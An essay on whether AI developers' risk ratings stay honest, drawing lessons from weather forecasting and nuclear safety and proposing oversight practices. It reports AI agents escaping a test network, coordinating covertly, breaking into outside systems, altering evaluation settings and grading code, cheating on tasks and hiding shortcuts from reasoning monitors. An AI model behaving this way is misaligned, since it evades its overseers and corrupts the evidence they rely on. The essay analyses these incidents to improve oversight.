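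In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from it and broke into Hugging Face. *The model may not be your biggest risk* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters for the exercise and that the test network was less isolated than the exercise assumed. Lorica adds that nobody appears to have noticed for days. METR investigated in August and reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI and METR also found that training had taught the agents to cheat on tasks and coordinate with one another, according to *Outside Auditors Open Up OpenAI's Agent Escape* (Linford, 2026).

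The "High" rating held up well, since the models turned out to be good at hacking. But it did not cover how likely a test network was to leak, or how long staff would take to notice. Monitors had a catch rate above 80% in artificial tests, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's May assessment. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of discovery, the chance of missing ten in a row would be about one in 10 million. Those tests were not of OpenAI's hacking exercise, but the gap is too large for the failures to have been independent. Most likely, nobody was effectively watching that part of the system.

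The agents may also have damaged the evidence that assessments depend on. OpenAI disclosed that on 19 July five of them ran commands on its research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. A safety team that relies on test scores would first have to check that the model had not altered the test.

OpenAI responded by announcing changes to its research systems, testing and monitoring, and by giving outside researchers access to its records. Newton (2026) notes in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no American law required OpenAI to publish this much detail. In August the company slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, Axios reported. That rating passed the first test because it changed a decision. But OpenAI acted on it only after a serious accident, so the case doesn't show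 that the same rating would have slowed a release in June.

California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the case goes far enough for the state to obtain internal documents, the public may learn whether OpenAI had ever estimated the chance of an escape. A high estimate that managers ignored would hurt the company in court, but having made no estimate might hurt it too, since OpenAI knew it was testing models that were skilled at hacking with their safety filters off.

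### What Anthropic found in its own records

The events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. In three cases, which the company reported on 30 July, Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside partner had misconfigured the tests, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection.

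The search missed some transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. So when the company rated the risk of sabotage as "very low but not negligible" in February, with Opus 4.6 as the featured model, it did not know that an early version of that model had recently broken into a real system.

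The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, while nine in 43 is about one in five, a rate nearly 10,000 times higher. Both figures could be correct, because the settings differed and "unsanctioned actions" is a broader category than breaking into a system. An analyst who had not chosen a definition beforehand could pick whichever figure gave the low or high estimate they wanted.

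Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It adds that earlier system cards had described both faults. The company had therefore documented this behaviour before anyone knew it had led to break-ins.

### From "very low" to "low"

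Anthropic first raised its rating for misalignment, which broadly means a model acting in ways its developers would find clearly objectionable, in the August *Risk Report*. The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic published an update for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a system card in June for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more restricted version of it.

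| Date | Rating of the risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | "Very low but not negligible" |
| April 2026 | "Very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 2026 | "Very low" |
| August 2026 | "Low" |

In April the assessors evidently thought the risk had risen, but the scale had no rating between "very low" and "low". The June system card first gave the risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in the relevant section, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary. The difference between these two ratings attracted headlines in August, even though it had recently appeared through a drafting error. Because the ratings were undefined, readers of the June card could not work out from the evidence which one was meant.

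In August Anthropic raised the rating in response to new evidence, which was the right direction, but its explanation was less straightforward. It cited the recent incidents but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and said it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the higher rating was unavoidable, because Anthropic rates one component of the total, the risk that somebody deliberately trains a model to misbehave, as "low", and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts.

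Ratings in words also make it hard to see how the evidence combines. Anthropic concludes that severe, widespread misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone undetected. It cites four lines of evidence, two of which it says make undetected misalignment "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose that someone who started at 50% would move to 20% after seeing only one of the "unlikely" lines, or to 35% after seeing only one of the "somewhat unlikely" lines. If the four lines are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 2%. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that models behave no better when they recognise a test, the probability could remain near 20%. A reader can't tell from the ratings which of these Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz thinks that models recognising tests could undermine the evidence much more than Anthropic allows.

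People inside Anthropic appear to have taken the rating seriously. The company gave a copy of Claude access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review the draft. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. They are unlikely to have argued over a document that nobody used, although some may have been thinking mainly of how the public would react. Claude also criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported, and Anthropic published that criticism.

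It is much harder to show that the rating changed a decision. Anthropic kept a somewhat stronger model, Model 2, for internal use, but told Axios that it often trained exploratory models it didn't intend to release. Staff continued to use Model 2 heavily. The company changed its security that summer in response to the incidents, and might have done so regardless of the report's findings.

### Eleven months without a filter

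The chemical and biological section of the August report contains the strongest evidence that risk assessment has not decayed into paperwork, but it also describes a serious failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the programs that block dangerous biological requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody reviewed flagged conversations.

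This gap opened when Anthropic first deployed the stronger safeguards that Karnofsky described as a success. The safeguards report had made staff careful about changing protections they knew about, but it could not do the same for a platform that nobody had listed. Such oversights can greatly increase the share of dangerous requests that get through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests wherever it runs, but engineers have left it off for 5% of traffic. The share that gets through is then 5% + 95% × 1% = 5.95%, about six times what a test of the filter would suggest.

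Afterwards Anthropic had a model scan every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors asked to attack the model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. By the rule of three, even if all 30 were harmless, about one in ten of the 378, or some 38 transcripts, could still be a problem. The small sample matters because Anthropic conceded that someone seeking a weapon could probably have got hired by a vendor for this kind of work. Still, the company judged it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

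Anthropic then corrected its published rating, writing that the February report had not considered these platforms and that the risk in February had been "low" instead of "very low". It also wrote that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems remained undiscovered. Contractors had already exploited another flaw on the same platforms, which exposed Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks.

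The developer raised an old estimate without knowing of any misuse, which is evidence against the argument for decay. The Next Web remarks that few safety reports correct their predecessors. The correction also fits Karnofsky's prediction, since under the old policy the same admission could have raised the question of a pause. But it came about four months after the gap closed, in the next scheduled report. The time needed to search 133 million exchanges may explain the delay, though a team under no pressure might still have published a short notice in April.

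### Thresholds that moved

Another change in the same report looks more like NASA's treatment of cracked turbine blades. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" a capable group. Since May 2026 it has covered a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may give such groups significant help, so they might have met the old threshold, but it says they do not meet the new one.

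The new threshold has advantages. Under Anthropic's definition, a model reaches it when a team with perhaps millions of dollars could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. Outsiders could more easily agree on whether a model had reached that point than on what "significantly help" means. But Anthropic could have published its finding under both definitions, so that readers could tell whether the result depended on the change. Mowshowitz now expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even then, because staff rushing towards a release will always find reasons to discount a result.

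The threshold for automated research also changed. The February survey was about replacing one entry-level researcher. Under the July policy, a model meets the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a main cause. If computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold, and doubling the speed of progress would make it 81-fold.

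According to Webull, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from automated research from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It said it was less confident because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use by mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so it was still unclear whether they had crossed it even after the definitions were changed.

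### Google DeepMind and xAI

Much less is on record about other developers. In August The Next Web wrote that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its failed safeguards. Since then, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) has disclosed a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

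Other developers can use those figures to check their own training for the same fault. The figures also give a measured example of a penalty that made problems less visible without removing them. An outside review had already found faults in Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming, so critics have been able to use the company's own documents to challenge it. That isn't enough to show whether the company's estimates of catastrophic risk change with the evidence.

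The public evidence on xAI concerns its organisation more than its risk assessments. Its 2025 framework had numerical limits but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying in 2026 that xAI had no safety department because everyone was responsible for safety. If that is accurate, it is unclear who would have to defend a risk estimate or notice that it was out of date. "Decay" may be the wrong word, since it implies that the framework once affected decisions.

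### What outsiders can't see

Of these documents, the February section on automated research comes closest to paperwork, because its main source of evidence could barely have contradicted its conclusion. The August correction on biological safeguards is the furthest from it. Most of the others give mixed results.

| Document | Sign of decay | Sign of the reverse | Unknown from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
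| Anthropic's February report | Survey unable to test a "very low" rating | Enough detail for METR to find errors | Whether any decision depended on it |
| Anthropic's August report | Weapons threshold narrowed as models improved | Higher ratings and a corrected old one | Whether "low" led to different decisions from "very low" |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings | A "High" rating did not lead to a secure test network | The rating for Astra slowed its release | Whether anyone had estimated the chance of an escape |
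| xAI's 2025 framework | No link between limits and releases | Limits that outsiders can test | Whether staff consult it |

Reviewers can fill in some of the unknowns, depending on what the company lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. For the November review of automated research, Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Even with that access, reviewers mostly see the evidence behind a rating, not the meeting where executives decided how to respond.

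Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. It said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

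We don't know how many employees "many" refers to, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Their doubts don't necessarily contradict the August ratings, which covered models only up to 15 July, because the employees may have meant newer ones. Anthropic's next risk report, which its policy calls for by about February 2027, should settle part of this. If it again rates the newest internal models as "low" without mentioning that many of the people who work with them disagree, that would be strong evidence of decay.

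## Where estimates have stayed honest, and what a lab safety team can copy

If estimates decay because high numbers have unwelcome consequences and low ones are hard to check, they should stay honest longer where forecasters have little to lose and events soon test their forecasts. Weather forecasting fits this description almost perfectly. Nuclear safety fits it only partly, which makes it the more useful comparison for AI developers.

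### Thirteen million rain forecasts

The US National Weather Service began issuing probabilities of rain nationwide in 1965. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (2011), Bickel, Floehr and Kim checked nearly 13 million forecasts from the Weather Service and two private companies against two years of records from 734 weather stations.

They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% before a wet day scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while one who says 20% scores 0.64. Skill is the percentage by which a forecaster's score improves on the score from always forecasting the average frequency of rain.

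| Days ahead | Weather Service, October to March | Weather Service, April to September | The Weather Channel, October to March | The Weather Channel, April to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 36% | 42% | 33% |
| 2 | 41% | 30% | 37% | 28% |
| 3 | 33% | 22% | 27% | 20% |
| 8 | No forecast | No forecast | −4% | −9% |

The forecasts were informative but imperfectly calibrated. In the warmer months, the Weather Service's forecasts for three days ahead gave an average 16% chance of rain, and it rained 22% of the time. When The Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained on 84% of those days.

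The Weather Channel also avoided forecasts of 50%, because it thought viewers would take them to mean that the forecaster didn't know. Rain fell only about 22% of the time, so a 50% forecast was actually a strong warning. This is a small but clear case of forecasters changing a number because of how people would react to it. Bickel and colleagues could detect it because they had millions of outcomes to count.

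Even a single forecaster gets quick feedback on rain forecasts. One who said 10% on 100 days when the true chance was 20% would see about 20 wet days instead of 10. If 10% were right, the chance of seeing 20 or more would be only about one in 500. The National Weather Service also has standing instructions for checking its own forecasts, called *Verification Procedures*.

Forecasters also gain little from giving a false probability. A farmer or an event organiser may lose a day's work because of a forecast of probable rain, but the forecast doesn't delay anything the forecaster wants to sell.

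### The reactor study that lost its summary

Nuclear engineers had a much harder task, because they began estimating the chance of a reactor meltdown before any large commercial plant had suffered one. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the Reactor Safety Study to help Congress decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents. Some officials also hoped to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes the doubts of Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

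The team used fault trees, diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. When the final report came out in October 1975, a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), had already taken over the AEC's regulatory work. In its press release, the NRC put the yearly chance of a reactor accident fatally injuring someone who lived near a plant at one in five billion.

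Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside reviewers led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error ranges were far too narrow. The study had too little data and dealt poorly with single events, such as fires, that disable several safety systems at once. Its calculations were so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to review them. Its executive summary, the part most people read, understated the uncertainty.

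Lewis and colleagues nevertheless judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more widely where there was enough data or expertise. Reviewers working for the electricity industry thought the study had probably overstated the risk about twelvefold, but they agreed that it had understated the uncertainty. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* puts the error ranges at 13 times too narrow.

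In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman sent Congress a statement withdrawing the agency's endorsement of the summary and calling the study's overall risk figure unreliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC told its staff to send the critique to every known recipient of the study and to attach it to all future copies. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

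Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small coolant leak and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect these findings. Public debate had focused on the study's estimate of total risk, its least reliable result, while the NRC neglected the more useful findings about where the risk came from.

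The accident revived the method. The NRC historian writes that analysts could now concentrate on making reactors safer because they no longer had to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies. This is the agency's own account, but its later actions support it. In 1989 the NRC published a draft successor study of five plants and ordered a peer review because so much regulation would depend on the study.

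*An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (Coyne, 2024) describes the system that followed. The NRC maintains 67 models covering every operating nuclear plant in the United States. Where possible, its staff compare them with the operators' own models and investigate the differences. Professional societies set standards for the operators' models, and peer reviewers check the models against them. The NRC combines the resulting probabilities with engineering judgement.

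The NRC also set up a programme in 1979, on the Lewis group's advice, to study accident precursors, events that could have led to core damage but didn't. For example, the South Texas plant lost outside power in July 2024. The reactor shut down automatically and the emergency generators started. Analysts worked out what else would have had to fail and put the chance of core damage at about four in a million. The programme counts most events as precursors if that chance is at least one in a million.

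*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) records 165 reports from plants in 2024. Analysts examined 24 of the events in detail and identified nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth that the plant had not reported in this way. There were 74 precursors in the ten years to 2024, and two accounted for about 65% of the total risk. One more event of that size would have changed the total considerably, so even this unusually good record gives an uncertain measure of overall risk.

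### The accidents outran the estimates

The sociologist John Downer thinks people trust nuclear risk estimates far too much. In *Disowning Fukushima* (2013), he points out that serious accidents have happened more often than official calculations implied. After each one, experts explained why it did not discredit the method, for example by treating the plant as exceptional. In *Empires built on sand* (2020), Downer and Ramana put the gap at orders of magnitude, though they accept that the exact figure depends on how one counts.

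A widely cited estimate before the 2011 Fukushima disaster was one severe accident per 100,000 years of reactor operation. The world's reactors had by then run for a combined 15,000 years or so, which implied about 0.15 severe accidents. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one each, there had been three, or 20 times as many. If the estimate had been right for every reactor, the chance of at least three would have been about one in 2,000. Counting the three Fukushima meltdowns separately brings the total to five.

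The industry can reasonably reply that nobody calculated that figure for a Soviet reactor like Chernobyl's, and that operators changed their plants after Three Mile Island. But if experts can find a reason to exclude every accident, no accident can refute the estimate, and it fails the third test for decay.

Downer also argues that engineers discuss their models' limits with one another but the public seldom hears about them. He quotes NRC guidance from 2004 advising staff not to say "I cannot guarantee". Confidence in low estimates may also have left plants unprepared. At Fukushima, operators borrowed torches from nearby homes to read their gauges.

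His objection is strongest against estimates of the total probability of a meltdown. It is weaker against comparisons, such as whether a plant's generators or its pumps pose the greater risk, because plants have thousands of records of parts failing. Nuclear regulators have kept these comparisons responsive to evidence for over forty years, but they have not shown that they can estimate how often the worst accidents will happen.

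### What made honesty cheaper

Weather forecasters and nuclear analysts both see outcomes often enough to learn from them. Forecasters see whether it rained, and nuclear analysts mostly see equipment failures. Other people also check their figures. If a nuclear plant operator halved a failure rate in its own model, it might have to explain why the NRC's model gave a different result.

Analysts also have less reason to bias an estimate when they use it to rank problems. Halving the calculated probability of every possible accident leaves the accidents in the same order, so the plant gains nothing. When the absolute figure matters, for example in deciding how long equipment may stay out of service, analysts have more reason to bias it, and the NRC relies on standards and peer review.

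AI developers could create some of these conditions. They see jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), monitoring failures and surprising test results every month. They could use risk estimates mainly to decide which safeguard to improve next, and have people with no stake in a launch check them. They can't rely on equipment records as the nuclear industry does, because AI models change too quickly for old failure rates to stay relevant.

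### Separate the people who estimate from the people who ship

A weather forecaster can predict rain freely because other people have to change their plans. An AI company can create a similar separation by assigning the risk estimate to staff whose pay, promotion and budget do not depend on the launch. The shuttle software testers worked this way, and moving nuclear regulation from the AEC to the NRC did something similar for a whole industry.

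A separate risk team costs money and needs its own access to the model and computing power. It also needs help from the engineers who built the model, because they know the most about its weaknesses. The team can also become too isolated. Lewis and colleagues recommended closer contact between the NRC's risk analysts and the staff who licensed reactors.

A common mistake is to separate the risk team from the teams it checks on the organisation chart but let the same executive set both budgets. Even after the Challenger accident, NASA's safety staff depended on the programmes they checked for funding. The head of an AI company's risk team should therefore have a budget fixed for the year and direct access to the board. The team should also attend launch meetings so that its estimates arrive in time to affect decisions.

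### Write down estimates and disagreements first

Before anyone discusses a launch, each assessor can write down a probability and a reason, and someone outside the team can store the answers with the date. People are less likely to drift towards the manager's opinion if they have already committed to their own, and the stored answers let others check any later claim to have known the outcome all along.

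Suppose seven assessors give 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The middle estimate is 1%, but the average is 3.6%, almost entirely because of one person. That person may have misunderstood the question or may have noticed a danger the others missed. The launch committee should hear the reason either way, and a report that gave only the group's agreed 1% would leave it out.

The Lewis report contains a good example of recorded dissent. The group recommended the method with conditions. In a one-sentence footnote, one member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. Four months later, the NRC told its staff to mention "the difficulty of placing high confidence on estimates" well below the values set by experience. The footnote probably influenced this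 instruction, because the wording is so close.

The practice takes little time, but it creates legal risk because a lawyer suing the company could use the 20% as evidence. Staff may respond by writing vaguely or by recording a token objection to every launch so that they are covered whatever happens. Asking for a number and a specific reason makes token objections easier to spot, because someone who gives 20% every time will soon have a record of overestimating smaller risks. It won't remove the legal risk, which the company may have to accept.

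### Score forecasts that events can settle

Scoring forecasts works best on questions whose answers become known every few months. An AI company might ask its safety team 20 such questions each quarter, including whether outsiders will report more than 30 confirmed jailbreaks by 31 March, whether monitoring will fail for more than an hour on any platform, and whether the next model will finish the practice cyberattack without help.

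The table shows the team's record after a year. With only 20 answers, the result for a single quarter would depend too much on luck.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| **Total** | **80** | **19** | **28** |

The team can tell likely problems from unlikely ones. Its Brier score is 0.175, while forecasting 35% every time, which is how often the events happened, would have scored 0.228. That makes the team's skill 23%, about the same as the Weather Service's skill at forecasting rain three days ahead in the warmer months, though the tasks are very different.

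But the forecasts are too optimistic. In every row, more problems occurred than predicted, and events given a 5% chance happened 15% of the time. If 5% had been right and the events were independent, the chance of six or more of them happening would have been about one in 70. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because one new jailbreak could cause several of the events.

Suppose the same team estimates a 1% chance of a severe cyberattack using the company's models in the next year. Before seeing the record, the board thinks the team is equally likely to be a good or poor judge of this risk. If the team is a good judge, 1% is right, and if it is a poor one, the true figure is 5%. The board's own estimate is therefore 3%. The board also assumes that a good judge of the rare harm has an 80% chance of being well calibrated on the quarterly questions, and a poor judge a 30% chance.

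| The team's record on quarterly questions | Chance that it is a good judge of the rare harm | The board's estimate of the rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 3% |
| Well calibrated | 73% | 2.1% |
| Poorly calibrated | 22% | 4.1% |

The team's record was poor, so the board should raise its estimate from 3% to about 4%. A good record would only have lowered it to about 2%, because the quarterly questions are an indirect test. The board also guessed the 80% and 30% figures. Nobody knows how well skill at forecasting jailbreaks carries over to forecasting catastrophes, and if it doesn't carry over at all, the board should stay at 3%.

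The record is more useful for checking particular steps in an estimate. The 1% annual risk in the earlier near-miss example rests partly on the assumptions that one serious attempt in ten gets past the safeguards and that one in ten of those escapes monitoring. If a year of forecasts and outcomes showed that both figures should be one in five, the total would rise to 4%. The forecasts would still provide no evidence about how often an undetected attempt ends in severe harm.

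A good forecasting record can't prove that a team is honest about rare harms. A forecast of next quarter's jailbreaks doesn't delay a launch, so the team has little reason to distort it. The company could also ask for forecasts on questions whose answers could delay a launch, such as whether the next model will reach a capability threshold. If the team is well calibrated on everything except those questions, it is probably responding to pressure.

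The forecasting might take an afternoon each quarter, plus time to settle the answers. The easiest way to spoil it is to choose easy questions. If the team added 80 events that almost certainly wouldn't happen, gave each a 1% chance and was right, its Brier score would halve to 0.088 with no improvement in its judgement. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the questions and decide the answers. Otherwise, a team that forecast few monitoring failures could decide that a borderline case doesn't count.

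### Collect near misses without punishing the people who report them

In May 2024 an operator at the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee closed a valve by mistake, which disabled one of two emergency cooling systems while the other was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and no accident followed. The plant still reported it, and inspectors identified the failure to follow procedures. Analysts also checked whether the event was serious enough to count as an accident precursor and decided it wasn't.

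An AI company could treat a disabled filter or an agent that leaves its test environment the same way. Staff who discover such a problem are often the ones who caused it, so they need to know that reporting it promptly won't hurt them. American pilots have this kind of protection. They can report their own mistakes to a program run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. An AI company could make the same promise while still punishing people who hide a problem or cause one deliberately.

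Nuclear reporting works differently because plants must report certain events and inspectors can hold them responsible, so its success doesn't show that reporting has to be free of blame. Inspectors are also a useful second source. They found one of the ten precursors in 2024 without the usual report from the plant. An AI company could have software search its logs for the same problems that staff report, then compare the results with the staff reports.

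Recording near misses takes analysts' time, and the growing list of failures is embarrassing. A good reporting scheme may make the company look less safe at first, because people report more. Managers who set a target for fewer near misses would probably get fewer reports instead. Definitions can also drift, so whenever the company adopts a new one, it should keep counting incidents under the old one for a while. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts every precursor in a public database, linked from its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page, so that outsiders can check its counts.

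### Use internal audit to check whether anyone used the estimate

Internal auditors work for the company but can report to its board without going through the executives who approve launches. They can read messages and meeting notes that no outsider will see, so they are well placed to find out whether an estimate affected a decision.

An auditor might pick ten launches and compare the date of each final estimate with the date executives approved the launch. If six estimates arrived after approval, the company has a problem, however good the estimates were. The auditor could also compare the assessors' private figures with the published rating and ask who made any changes. The auditor can do both checks without knowing the true probability of a catastrophe.

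The evidence for internal audit is mixed. Shell, for example, did not act on its auditors' warnings about bonuses until after the scandal over its oil reserves. Auditors who know more about accounting than about AI may also stick to easy questions, such as whether every form is signed. The company can lend them a technical expert from another team, and the board can ask for the dates and changed figures instead of a count of completed forms.

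### Give outside reviewers the unredacted evidence

Outside reviewers have no stake in a product launch, but they can only judge the evidence they see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits in which independent experts get secure access to a company's models, training processes, governance records and staff. The auditors would choose their own measures of safety instead of confirming results the company had selected. The board and executives would receive the full report, and the public might see a summary.

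The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice in AI. The second relies less on what the company tells the auditors and covers the organisation as well as its models. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this in practice. Findings at any level would expire when the facts behind them changed, so a company could not keep citing an audit of an old model.

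Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider a narrower review of whether a company follows its own safety framework. Employees sometimes tell an outsider about problems they have not mentioned to senior managers, and research in other fields suggests that people work more carefully when they expect an audit. But a company with a weak framework can still pass. Homewood and colleagues also warn that reviews of vague commitments, such as saying the company "may" consult experts, could become box-ticking.

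Reviewers also have an incentive to keep their clients, and a small firm may depend heavily on one. This could be a serious problem in AI because there are only a few leading developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial ties, that companies be unable to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also want a separate body to oversee auditors, and other ways of paying them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing, but their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

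Even when reviewers have access, employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a launch. A review that shows managers knew of a danger and did nothing could also help prove negligence in court. Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Reviews also take up senior managers' time and expose secrets. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents linked to third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

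A review can still have no effect on what the company releases. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, an accounting firm looks at public documents and organisation charts, the company announces that a review took place, and no finding delays anything. That kind of review could easily become paperwork. In the most thorough version, reviewers examine technical systems and interview staff, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in key areas, which would give managers a reason to argue with the reviewers.

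### Whether a high estimate should have consequences

If a high risk estimate automatically delays a launch, the people responsible for the launch have a reason to push the estimate down, as banks did when their estimates determined how much capital they needed. But executives can ignore a high estimate that has no consequences. When Anthropic dropped its implied commitment to pause in February 2026, it made honesty easier but also made its risk reports easier to ignore.

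Weather forecasts have stayed honest because the people who act on them are not the people who make them. An AI company can only partly copy this separation, since everyone who works there has some interest in its success, but it has several other options.

| Option | Why it reduces shading | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Base firm limits on tests that outsiders can repeat, not on the estimate | Others would notice a false test result | The test may say little about harm, or the company may change it |
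| Require stronger safeguards in steps as the estimate rises | A small change in the estimate never decides a whole launch | Each step still gives the company something to gain |
| Make executives answer the estimate in writing | A high figure brings an explanation, not an automatic delay | Executives may give the same answer every time |
| Have outsiders make the estimate | They don't lose money if the launch is late | They know less and may want to keep the client |
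| Protect honest high estimates from legal penalties | The company has less to fear from a record | It may shelter a company that ignores the warning |

The second option only partly removes the incentive to underreport. Suppose a company delays any launch with a risk above 0.5%, at a cost of $200 million. A team that believes the risk is 0.6% can avoid that cost by reporting 0.5%. If the company instead spends $20 million on safeguards for each 0.1 percentage point of risk, the same change saves only $20 million. But a team that believes the risk is 1% and reports 0.4% still saves $120 million. German banks reported figures that were too low even though the capital they needed rose gradually with their estimates.

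The most promising approach seems to be requiring a written response to risk estimates and setting firm test limits that can block a launch. Suppose the team reports a 1% risk. Within a week, the chief executive has to add safeguards, delay the launch or explain in writing why the company accepts the risk. The board and the outside reviewers receive the response along with each assessor's estimate. Separately, the company doesn't launch if testers get past its safeguards within 40 hours, whatever the estimate. The team can then report 1% without automatically stopping the launch, and lowering the estimate wouldn't allow the company to launch a model that failed the test.

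The firm limit works only for dangers that a test can reveal. For the rest, the company depends on executives taking the estimate seriously, and a chief executive under pressure could accept every risk with a short written justification. NASA's managers launched the space shuttle in 2006 despite a written risk rating of "probable/catastrophic". The board would therefore need the power to overrule the chief executive, and would have to use it occasionally.

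Signing such an answer would also create evidence for a future lawsuit, so the company's lawyers would probably want it to be vague. The board could refuse any answer that didn't state the estimate and what would change the decision. An executive unwilling to sign on those terms could delay the launch or add the safeguards.
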